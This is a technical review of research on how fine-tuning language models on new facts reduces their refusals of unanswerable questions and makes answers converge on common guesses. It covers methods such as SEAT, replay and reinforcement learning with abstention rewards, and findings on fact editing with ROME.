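Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *SEAT*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on material that neither model could have seen: contracts between invented companies, profiles of invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025. Then they asked about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Before fine-tuning, the models declined such questions. Human judges counted a reply as a proper refusal only if it clearly admitted not knowing and referred to the question's subject. The table shows the percentage of proper refusals after fine-tuning.

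| Method | Llama, contracts | Llama, authors | Llama, news | Qwen, contracts | Qwen, authors | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| R-Tuning | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Replay | 81 | 49 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 78 |
| SEAT | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

All five methods taught the models nearly all of the new material, so the differences in refusals don't come from differences in learning. Replay mixed the new facts with an equal number of questions the model couldn't answer, as examples of refusing. It preserved between half and four fifths of the refusals, as one would expect if a lack of such examples were a large part of the problem. R-Tuning also trains a model to express uncertainty, but only after giving an answer, which may be why it hardly helped here.

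Supervised fine-tuning can also increase refusals if the data contain the right examples. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. It counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for clarification. One of the models was Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and so did the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. The exception was questions that left out necessary context, on which abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. Too many refusals in the data,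 however, can teach a model to reply "I don't know" regardless of the question.

### When unfamiliar questions stop looking unfamiliar

A lack of refusals in the data explains why a model becomes more willing to answer in general, but not why it stops treating questions it can answer differently from questions it can't. Shen and colleagues asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis's, but the announcement came after Llama's training data ended. Before fine-tuning, the model replied that it had no information about such an announcement. After full fine-tuning on the invented contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and after LoRA training it answered "Ringo Starr's".

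The researchers looked for changes inside the model by taking the final-layer vector at the last token of each question. They found the main directions in which these vectors varied across the questions about things that don't exist, then projected questions from other datasets onto the same directions. Before fine-tuning, questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, lay apart from those about the contracts and the invented authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped, even though the model had never been trained on the invented authors. LoRA also reduced the separation. A projection onto a few directions can hide differences in the others, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model had lost the distinction entirely.

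Shen and colleagues also derive an inequality that links lost refusals to movement of these vectors. Let h be the final vector for a question and W the readout matrix that turns it into logits. Let S be a score between 0 and 1 for the model's tendency to decline, calculated from the logits. Moving h by some distance changes the logits by at most that distance times ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any vector. If S changes by at most L for each unit of change in the logits, then averaging over unanswerable questions gives

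|average S after − average S before| ≤ L × ‖W‖ × average of ‖h after − h before‖

The refusals therefore can't disappear unless the final vectors for unanswerable questions move. The inequality doesn't show that this movement causes refusals to disappear, since a vector can move a long way without affecting S. It also assumes that training leaves the readout W unchanged, which is true of Pletenev and colleagues' adapters, but full fine-tuning normally changes W too. When W is fixed, the result is nearly a truism, because the logits depend only on h. A better test is to use a method that holds these vectors in place and check whether the model still refuses.

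SEAT, the method in the last row of the table, combines two ways of doing this. One is sparse updating: the researchers choose a random subset of the weights to train and freeze the rest, with the best results at 80 percent frozen. The other is a penalty on questions with swapped names. For each training example, they make a copy in which a random invented name replaces the subject. They then compare the trained model's predictions on the copy with those of the original model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

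loss = loss on the new facts + γ × KL(original model's predictions, trained model's predictions)

In the experiments, γ was 1. The contract data includes a question about the address of a company called Wnzatj SAS, with the answer "941 Tncnje Way". The model has to learn this address, but when the same question names a different company, it has to reply as it did before training, usually by declining. In the single-step formula, the two questions have similar keys. The penalty counteracts the part of the update that acts on what the keys share and leaves the part that depends on the company's name.

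For Llama trained on the contracts, the penalty alone preserved 63 percent of refusals, sparse updating alone 81 percent, and the two together 95 percent. Sparse updating alone was less reliable on questions close to the training data. When asked for the delivery address in a contract it hadn't been trained on, the model trained with only sparse updating made up a street in Brussels, while the model trained with both measures declined to answer. Models trained with SEAT still answered 99 percent of well-known factual questions correctly, so the method didn't achieve its scores by making them refuse everything.

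Shen and colleagues attribute the effect of sparse updating to smaller movements of the internal vectors. They prove that freezing weights can't lengthen a step if the learning rate stays the same, but in the experiments with Llama they doubled the learning rate for sparse training. Freezing 80 percent of the weights at random makes a step about √0.2, or 0.45, times as long as a full one at the same learning rate, and about 0.9 times as long at double the rate. That difference is too small to explain why refusals rose from 0 to 81 percent. The researchers did find that vectors for unseen questions moved less when they froze more weights, so something other than step length must have helped limit the movement.

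Interpretability research suggests more specifically what the model loses. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into many separate features. It found that some features respond to names familiar to the model and others respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening a feature for familiar names could make the chat model invent details about an unfamiliar subject, and strengthening one for unfamiliar names could make it decline questions about a familiar subject. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them.

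On this account, a model can stop refusing even though it is still able to refuse. Training on confident answers about unfamiliar names could strengthen the familiarity signal until it suppresses refusal for any name. This would fit the overlap that Shen and colleagues found and explain why a penalty on swapped names helps. It is still a hypothesis, because neither of the two interpretability studies tested it by fine-tuning a model on new facts.

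### Short answers in place of long replies

Fine-tuning on bare answers also changes how a model writes. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own replies to general instructions averaged about 340. After standard fine-tuning, the median reply on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter urging a friend to vote, one model replied only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

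Scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points. On MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the answer options, scores changed by an average of 0.4 points. Much of the damage was therefore to how the models replied rather than to their stored knowledge.

The researchers prevented most of the decline by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions and keeping the trained model's predictions on those replies close to the original's. This replay reduced the average decline over all five benchmarks from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned about as many new facts as they did without it. When the researchers applied the constraint to the answers in the fact data instead, the instruction-following score still fell by 43 points, compared with about 3 points when they applied it to the general replies.

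Shi and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so the connection is an inference. Refusals tend to be long. Llama's reply to the question about Kevin Farrell, for example, was 44 words long and ended with an offer of help. A model that has learned to reply in a few words is unlikely to produce a refusal like that. But "Unknown" is as short as most answers, so a preference for short replies doesn't explain why the model almost never declines. Pletenev and colleagues also gave the untrained Llama four short worked examples with every question, and it still declined 3,189 times, so short answers in the prompt were evidently not enough to stop it from declining.

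It is also unclear whether replaying general instructions would protect refusals. Shi and colleagues replayed instructions for tasks such as mathematics, code and translation, and their results suggest that replay mainly protects behaviour in the situations those instructions cover. SEAT's penalty applies the same kind of constraint, but to questions that the original model would decline.

### Reinforcement learning without target answers

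Training can make a model refuse less often even when it provides no target answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way on competition mathematics. Each model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else.

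Suppose a model gets the same reward for correctly answering a solvable problem as for declining an unsolvable one. Answering then has a higher average reward whenever the answer is more likely to be right than the problem is to be unsolvable. If all the training problems are solvable, declining is never rewarded, so even a guess with a one percent chance of success has a higher average reward than a refusal.

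After standard training on solvable problems, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often, and in some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80 percent. On a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 to 8 percent. The researchers then made 10 percent of the training problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Trained on this mix, Qwen declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 79 percent, whereas it had declined none after standard training. The smallest model reached only 4 percent and needed a larger share of unsolvable problems.

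The 85 percent refusal rate is far above the original 30 percent. Song and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal behaviour, but training on the unsolvable problems seems to have given the model a new and much stronger tendency to decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on solvable mathematics fell moderately, from 90 to 85 percent on grade-school problems and from 57 to 50 percent on a set of 40 competition problems.

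The tendency carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and the same model declined 99 percent of them. The researchers didn't test ordinary factual questions, so the model may have become too ready to decline those too. Their reward also gives nothing for declining a solvable problem that is too hard for the model, so it trains the model to recognize defective questions. But most of the refusals in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment were responses to sound questions that their model didn't have the answers to.

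Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 also abstained less often after its last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check. They also found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' developers had used supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, so reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of reasoning training with this effect. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answers.

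Some of this difference may arise when the model reasons rather than during training. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to the game Minecraft after a cut-off date. For 13 models, they could switch step-by-step reasoning on or off without changing any weights. When these models had no documents to consult, switching reasoning on significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of them and significantly raised it in none. In many cases, the model switched from saying it didn't know to claiming that the feature didn't exist.

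### What refusals cost

Some refusals are worth losing because the model could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each with a conclusion that was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the questions. When "Cerulean" or "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", the models chose the new word almost as often. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options had little effect.

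When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66 percent right. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models would be expected to score this well if they could solve about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. They got 79 percent right across all the questions without the option, so the declined questions were harder than average, and the refusals gave some information about what the models could solve. These were logic puzzles with all the premises supplied, and a guess at an open factual question is much less likely to be right.

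Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, appears to produce many of these unnecessary refusals. In Google's smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the versions without it, but the difference largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. If a model declines a question for this reason, fine-tuning that removes the refusal can reveal an answer the model already had.

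Training a model to decline more often can also make it refuse questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned to abstain when it lacks support for an answer. With retrieved documents, it correctly abstained on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. A few of these refusals were reasonable, because the search failed to retrieve the intended passage for 9 percent of the answerable questions, but other models correctly answered many of the other questions it refused. Trust-Align 3B and two other models trained to abstain had about the same trade-off between abstaining and answering as the best ordinary models.

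The downside also depends on how a method expresses uncertainty. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that keeps the answer and adds a marker for "I don't know" after it. The researchers sampled five answers to each training question from Llama 3.2-3B to estimate how well the model knew the fact, and added the marker to the target answer if all five were wrong. On three sets of questions, the trained model put the marker on 4 to 22 percent of its correct answers, compared with 44 to 75 percent for R-Tuning. Accuracy was at most two points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

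However, this method isn't well suited to adding facts. It weights each training example by how often the model got the fact right before training, from one sixth for never to 1 for always. New facts therefore influence training the least, and the model learns to mark them as unknown.

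## Why many questions start to receive the same answer

A model that no longer declines questions has to answer every one, and after a little fine-tuning it may give the same answer thousands of times. In the experiment by Pletenev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of the 21,036 questions under ten different prompts, for a total of about 210,000 answers. After training on ten new facts, it answered "Alençon", a town in Normandy, 9,393 times, or about 4.5 percent of the time. Before training, its most frequent answer was "Animalia", the scientific name for the animal kingdom, which it gave 661 times.

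The table shows how many different answers the model gave after each run and, in brackets, how often it gave each one on average. The untrained model gave 48,136 different answers, each an average of 3.72 times.

| New facts | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,084 (4.17) | 46,966 (4.31) | 43,766 (4.81) |
| 10 | 22,804 (9.22) | 22,148 (9.38) | 36,798 (5.71) |
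| 50 | 37,394 (5.62) | 52,253 (4.02) | 47,734 (4.40) |
| 100 | 49,403 (4.26) | 53,576 (3.92) | 59,914 (3.51) |
| 500 | – | 48,446 (4.34) | 57,114 (3.68) |

The drop is largest with ten new facts, and several of the larger runs produced more different answers than the untrained model. Most of that increase comes from the counting method. Multiplying the untrained model's number of different answers by its average number of repeats gives about 179,000 answers, not 210,000. The gap is close to ten refusals for each of the 3,189 questions it declined, so the counts evidently leave refusals out, which gave the trained models some 31,000 more answers to count. By average number of repeats, only two runs were more varied than the untrained model, and only slightly.

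Alençon wasn't the only answer that became more common. Pletenev and colleagues also report how much the number of repeats varied from answer to answer. This figure rose from 11 before training to 97 after training on ten new facts, and to 167 when the researchers added ten known ones. They call it a variance, but it must be a standard deviation, since 9,393 repeats of one answer would alone produce a variance of about 3,900. Alençon can account for at most two fifths of the variance that the figures after training imply, so other very frequent answers must account for the rest.

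### The best guess without reading the question

A model that knows nothing useful about a training question can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the best it can do in this way a "blind guess":

P(blind) = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, s(i)) over all unfamiliar training examples i

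Here L is the training loss and s(i) is what the model learns from in each example, either a target answer (in supervised fine-tuning) or a reward function (in reinforcement learning). The question doesn't appear in the formula, so P is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns this distribution from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data and later defaults to it on other unfamiliar questions.

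With cross-entropy loss, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the unfamiliar examples. Suppose the target is London in six of ten such examples, Paris in three and Lyon in one. Guessing with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.90. Equal probabilities give 1.10, and a more confident guess of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 gives 1.21. The single-step formula gives the same result. Each example pushes the logit of London by an amount proportional to 1 − p if London is the target and to −p if it isn't, where p is the model's probability for London. Over the ten examples, the pushes add up to 6 − 10p, which is zero at p = 0.6.

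If London is the answer to 60 percent of the training questions, a model that has learned this frequency and always writes its most probable answer will answer London to every unfamiliar question. The same can happen when London is only slightly more common than any other answer.

### Tests with letters, refusals and rewards

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, by changing what it learned from the unfamiliar examples and keeping everything else the same. One test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They classed a question as unfamiliar if, before fine-tuning, the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 percent. In one version of the training data, the targets A, B, C and D were equally common. In the other, half of the unfamiliar questions had B as the target and half had C.

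Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25 percent for each letter, while the second's approached 50 percent each for B and C. The second model moved towards B and C even when the correct answer was A or D.

Training on one set of multiple-choice questions can also affect answers to another. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to match the spread of people's answers in opinion surveys. On almost all of 15 MMLU topics, the model then spread its probabilities more evenly and answered less accurately. The paper suggests that training on answer letters had disrupted how the model used letters in other tasks. The results are compatible with blind guessing, but the comparison doesn't separate familiar questions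 from unfamiliar ones.

For open questions, Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA and classed a question as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. They trained one model to give the true answer to every question. They trained a second to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and a third to give that answer to the same number of questions, chosen regardless of familiarity. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third gave that answer about equally often however familiar the question was.

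The model thus learned to refuse selectively only when the refusals in its training data were attached to questions it couldn't answer. The test provides less evidence about answers such as Alençon. The first model's blind guess is spread over thousands of training answers, but the researchers only counted its wrong answers and didn't check whether they followed that distribution.

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and compared two rewards for abstaining, 0 and −3. If an answer has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is

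2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

When abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected reward only if the model's probability of being correct, q, is above 0.6. When abstaining loses 3 points, answering has a higher expected reward at any q above 0. A random choice among four letters has an expected reward of −1.75, which is worse than abstaining in the first case and better in the second. As questions became less familiar, the models abstained more under the first scheme and guessed more under the second. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, most of which give a model no credit for admitting uncertainty.

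Reinforcement learning could in principle narrow the answers further than supervised fine-tuning does. Expected reward is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer, so in the London example a model guessing blind would do best to answer London every time, rather than 60% of the time. When the answer letters are equally common, as in the MMLU test, no guess is better than any other.

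The same effect appears in reward models, which predict how good an answer is when checking every answer is impractical. A reward model gave unfamiliar answers high or low scores depending on how the unfamiliar examples in its training data had been scored. When those examples all had high scores, it gave high scores even to unfamiliar answers that were wrong. Kang and colleagues used this effect by training a reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B. Llama made most of its mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so its texts on those subjects tended to have low scores. The researchers then used the reward model to train a language model to write biographies, and 64 percent of the facts in them were true. The figure was 53 percent with a reward model trained on texts by GPT-3.5, and 47 percent after supervised fine-tuning alone.

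### Why ten facts have more effect than a hundred

If n training answers are all different, the blind guess gives each a probability of 1/n and has a loss of ln n, which is 2.3 for ten answers, 4.6 for a hundred and 8.0 for 3,000. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of one in a thousand before training, its loss starts at 6.9. With ten answers, it can remove two thirds of this loss just by learning which answers occur. With a hundred, it can remove one third. With 3,000, it can't remove any this way, because the blind guess has a higher loss than the model started with.

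The larger runs also had more updates. With ten facts, all of the roughly ten updates pushed the model towards the same ten answers. A hundred facts fill seven batches, so ten passes make about 70 updates, and a batch with different answers makes the previous batch's answers less likely. More updates also give the model time to connect each answer with its own question. In the linear-memory account of Kaplan and colleagues, all old facts share a push towards the new answers, and this push fades as the model learns the new facts.

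The learning rate probably made the effect stronger. Pletenev and colleagues used 0.001, a hundred times the rate Kang and colleagues used with a higher-rank LoRA adapter. Large steps are hard to correct in a run of only ten updates. Without the same counts at a lower rate, it isn't clear how much of the convergence is specific to these settings.

One comparison in the table supports the emphasis on unfamiliar examples. After training on ten new facts, the model gave 22,804 different answers. After about the same number of updates on one new fact and ten known ones, it gave 43,766. But known facts don't always do this much to keep answers varied. The model gave fewer different answers after training on ten new facts and a hundred known ones than after training on a hundred new facts alone.

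The blind guess doesn't explain the result of training on a single new fact. Giving that fact's answer to every question would bring the loss to zero, yet the number of different answers barely changed. The loss is just as low if the model gives that answer only to the question it was trained on, so the formula can't predict which will happen.

The second problem is that most of the over-produced answers don't seem to have been training targets. Of the facts that went from HighlyKnown to Unknown after training on ten facts, 29 percent got an over-produced answer but only 4 percent got a trained one. A blind guess would always be a trained answer. Training also changes the model's internal vectors, which can raise the logits of answers similar to the trained ones. This may be how a town that wasn't a target became such a common answer, but Pletenev and colleagues didn't test it. The model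 had also always answered the questions in this group correctly before training, so it had no need to guess.

### Common answers come before individual facts

A model also learns frequencies first when it acquires facts from scratch. Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. They measured the loss on the words that state an attribute and compared it with a "no knowledge" baseline. This is the lowest loss that a model can reach if it knows how common each value is but nothing about individual people. It equals the entropy of the values:

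H = −(sum of q(y) ln q(y) over all values y)

Here q(y) is the share of people with value y. If 60 percent were born in London, 30 percent in Paris and 10 percent in Lyon, H is 0.90, the same as the loss of the blind guess above. Unlike the blind guess, this guess takes the relation into account, so the model gives a city for a birthplace and a company for an employer.

Learning went through three phases:

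1. In a very short first phase, the model learned how common the values of each attribute were and reached the baseline.
2. The loss then stayed at that level for a time roughly proportional to the number of people in the data.
3. Finally, the model learned which value belonged to which person, and the loss fell below the baseline.

The order follows from how often each pattern occurs. If 100 of 1,000 people work for the same company, training on any of their biographies makes the model more likely to produce the company's name after words such as "currently works for". The model can learn that a particular person works there only from that person's biographies. Zucchet and colleagues add that a model has to see several biographies of someone before it can tell that the details belong to that person.

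They also found that the model's attention was one reason. During the first phase, the model attended less to the name and more to the words that indicate the attribute, which are enough to predict common values. To test whether this mattered, they trained new models using attention patterns copied from various points in an earlier training run. The plateau disappeared with patterns from after the second phase, while patterns from the first phase slowed learning even more than those of an untrained model.

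A model doesn't always fall back on frequencies when a name is unfamiliar. Once the models had learned about individual people, they gave confident wrong answers about people they had never seen, although with less confidence than for people in their training data. Their loss on these unseen people was worse than the baseline of guessing from the frequencies. The models in Kang and colleagues' tests had learned such a fallback from unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning.

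### Answering from the relation and ignoring the subject

A guess based on the relation could also explain why a model gives a common answer to a question it knew the correct answer to. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, show how this works in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The prompt has two tokens, a subject s and a token r that asks for a relation. The logit of answer y is a weighted average of what the model has stored for each of them:

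z(y) = β × V(y, s) + (1 − β) × V(y, r)

V(y, s) is the support for answer y stored with the subject s, V(y, r) is the support stored with the relation r, and β is the share of attention that goes to the subject. When y is the correct answer, Ghosal and colleagues call V(y, s) the salience of the fact. They prove a lower bound on salience that rises with the number of times the fact appears in pre-training.

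Suppose someone asks for the occupation of a little-known sculptor. The subject supports "sculptor" with 4, the relation supports "actor" with 3, and all other values are 0. With β = 0.5, "sculptor" wins by 2.0 to 1.5. With β = 0.4, "actor" wins by 1.8 to 1.6, even though the fact is still stored. For a famous sculptor with a salience of 8, "sculptor" wins as long as β is above 0.27. A moderate loss of attention to the subject therefore changes answers about obscure subjects but not famous ones.

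Fine-tuning can lower β for every subject at once. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a gradient step shifts attention to the token whose stored support does more to correct the current error. For a poorly stored fact, that can be the relation token. The step then raises this token's attention score, which is shared by every question about the relation. Training on obscure actors thus reduces attention to all names in questions about occupations, while training on well-stored facts increases it.

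One experiment tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on questions about countries, sports and occupations, using only those with the answers USA, soccer and actor. One copy of the model was trained on the half of these questions with popular subjects, such as Chrysler, and another on the half with obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects got 44.5 percent right and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4 percent, compared with 20.1 percent before fine-tuning.

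Both halves had the same relations and the same three answers, so the gap of 7 points must come from the subjects. The two models did about equally well on the 20 percent of test questions with the most popular subjects, and the gap appeared when the test included less popular ones, as the theory predicts. The model trained on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the subject's name. But on questions whose answers it had never seen in training, even this model did much better than before fine-tuning. The three repeated answers didn't displace the others, which is another sign that the convergence on Alençon needed more than a small set of training answers.

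The pattern also appeared with ordinary training data. On history questions from MMLU, Llama scored 61.4 percent after training on the half of the data it had already learned best, 55.6 percent after training on the other half, and 58.8 percent after training on all of it. On two sets of short-answer questions, training on a random half worked almost as well as training on the best-learned half. Including some well-learned facts was apparently enough to prevent most of the damage.

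### Whether attention is the cause

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the attention account in more detail. They worked mainly with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and repeated key experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They invented 3,000 people, trained the model on the facts for 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and birth year. When all the facts for one attribute were new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people who were in the earlier training but not in the fine-tuning. As the number of new facts in the data rose, the model's attention to names fell and it got more answers wrong. Even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy if the data contained no previously learned facts about the same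 attribute.

To test whether attention is a cause and not just a correlate, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. Accuracy improved both on the affected attribute and on real questions based on Wikidata, a database of facts. On the Wikidata questions, however, attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty. The attention layers evidently matter, but the amount of attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

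Two of their other results support the account more clearly. A model trained on new facts and then on a small set of known ones did better than a model trained on the same data in random order. The benefit extended to attributes that the known facts didn't cover, which suggests that the known facts restored a general way of answering.

The researchers also varied the questions used to test a model that had learned new facts in a reasoning task. Accuracy fell by 16.6 percent on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 percent on questions with the same meaning but different wording. We would expect the larger drop on similarly worded questions if training shifts the model's attention to the words around the name.

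Other experiments point to the feed-forward layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only these layers, the model got 78.2 percent of the held-out known facts right, compared with 78.0 percent after training all layers. When they trained only the attention layers, it got 93.1 percent right but learned just 1 percent of the new facts, so this run doesn't show what attention layers do when a model learns. Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention patterns stayed stable when they fine-tuned their small models.

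The update in Ghosal and colleagues' proof changes the attention matrices, which Pletenev and colleagues didn't train, so it can't have caused the answers to converge on Alençon. A similar effect could still have occurred indirectly. A model calculates attention from vectors that earlier feed-forward layers have changed, so training those layers can reduce the attention a name receives even when the attention matrices are frozen.

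Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether learning to guess explains the loss of known facts. They taught a model the countries of a million invented places. Accuracy on known facts fell by 38 points when the names were made from parts of real place names, but by only 4 when the names were random identifiers. The questions and countries were similar in both cases, so a habit of guessing common countries should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. But their smallest runs had 1,000 new facts, and a model that has seen only ten facts in ten updates may still rely on such a guess.

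## When a trained answer is reproduced, and where else it appears

Alençon was apparently not a trained answer, but trained answers can also appear in response to other questions, even when they are rare words. A model that has learned an answer can give it when asked the training question, use it correctly when a question is reworded or requires an inference, or give it where it is wrong. Tests of added facts often use only the training questions, which the models in Pletenev and colleagues' study nearly always answered correctly.

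### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching an invented fact, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. One training set repeated the statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences, and contrasts with the common belief that the fact contradicts. They used 247 facts and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

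The researchers then asked the model five types of new questions. Two types asked for the fact itself, in either familiar or different words. The others asked the model to apply the fact (how do you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid?), to combine it with other knowledge (would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?), or to say how the metal differs from an ordinary one. Strict grading required the right conclusion, such as that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted replies that stated the relevant fact without answering the question, such as "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C".

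The difference between the two grades shows how often a model recites a fact without using it. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. The result was similar for both model sizes with LoRA, and for the smaller model with full fine-tuning.

Training longer on the repeated statement, for 192 steps instead of 24, did not make the model consistently better at applying or combining the facts. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which may have given them an unfair advantage, so the researchers also trained on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or a restatement of it. Varied wording alone still reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

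A model that gives the melting point when asked about the vessel is still on the right subject. When O'Neill and colleagues trained the smaller model on twenty facts one after another, using repeated statements, its wrong answers often drew on other subjects. They looked at the earlier facts on which the model now failed every question. Of its 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (69 percent) contained something from a fact it had learned later. When they trained the model on varied examples instead, it failed every question on only three earlier facts, and 1 percent of its wrong answers about those facts contained later material.

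This difference may come from the total size of the weight change as well as from variety. The researchers note that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on varied examples. This would be expected if steps on the same sentence change the weights in nearly the same direction, so that the changes add up. A larger total change could then also affect answers to other questions.

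### Edited facts that come out in the wrong place

Researchers who edit single facts had found misplaced answers earlier. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME, the rank-one editing method of Meng and colleagues, to make a GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The researchers call such edits "loud facts". The edit also raised the probability of related words, such as "Vatican".

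The usual test had missed this because its questions about neighbouring facts didn't mention the edited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement before each test question and counted how often the correct answer was still more probable than the edited one. For GPT-J edited with ROME, adding the statement lowered this share from 79 to 33 percent. It also lowered the share for an unedited model, from 83 to 63 percent, so a little under half of the drop is not due to the edit.

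Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how likely a model is to give an edited answer to other questions. Their standard example changes the model's answer for the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that GPT-J assigns to the edited answer on questions where that answer is wrong.

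| Type of question | Example | Unedited | ROME | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different relation | When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6 | 54.2 | 37.5 |
| Same relation, different subject | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3 | 2.5 | 56.5 |
| Inference from the edited fact | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3 | 41.0 | 42.5 |

ROME spreads the answer to other questions about Microsoft but hardly at all to questions about other companies, while plain fine-tuning spreads it to both. The contrast is sharper in GPT-2 XL. After ROME, the edited answer gets 35.4 percent on questions about the same subject and 1.0 percent on questions about the same relation, compared with 2.8 and 12.0 percent after fine-tuning. This is consistent with ROME's correction for directions that many keys share. Plain gradient descent lacks that correction, so much of the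 update's effect carries over to a question that shares only the words "who is the founder of".

A gentler edit affects other answers less but also works less well. When Zhang and colleagues capped how far each weight could move during fine-tuning, the edited answer's probability on other companies stayed at 1.4 percent. But the model often failed to give the new answer when they reworded the edited question, and they don't regard these edits as successful. Strengthening an edit has the opposite effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that inserting extra copies of an edit raised accuracy on two-step questions but also made the model more likely to stop at the intermediate answer, which would be like answering "Steve Jobs" when asked for a university.

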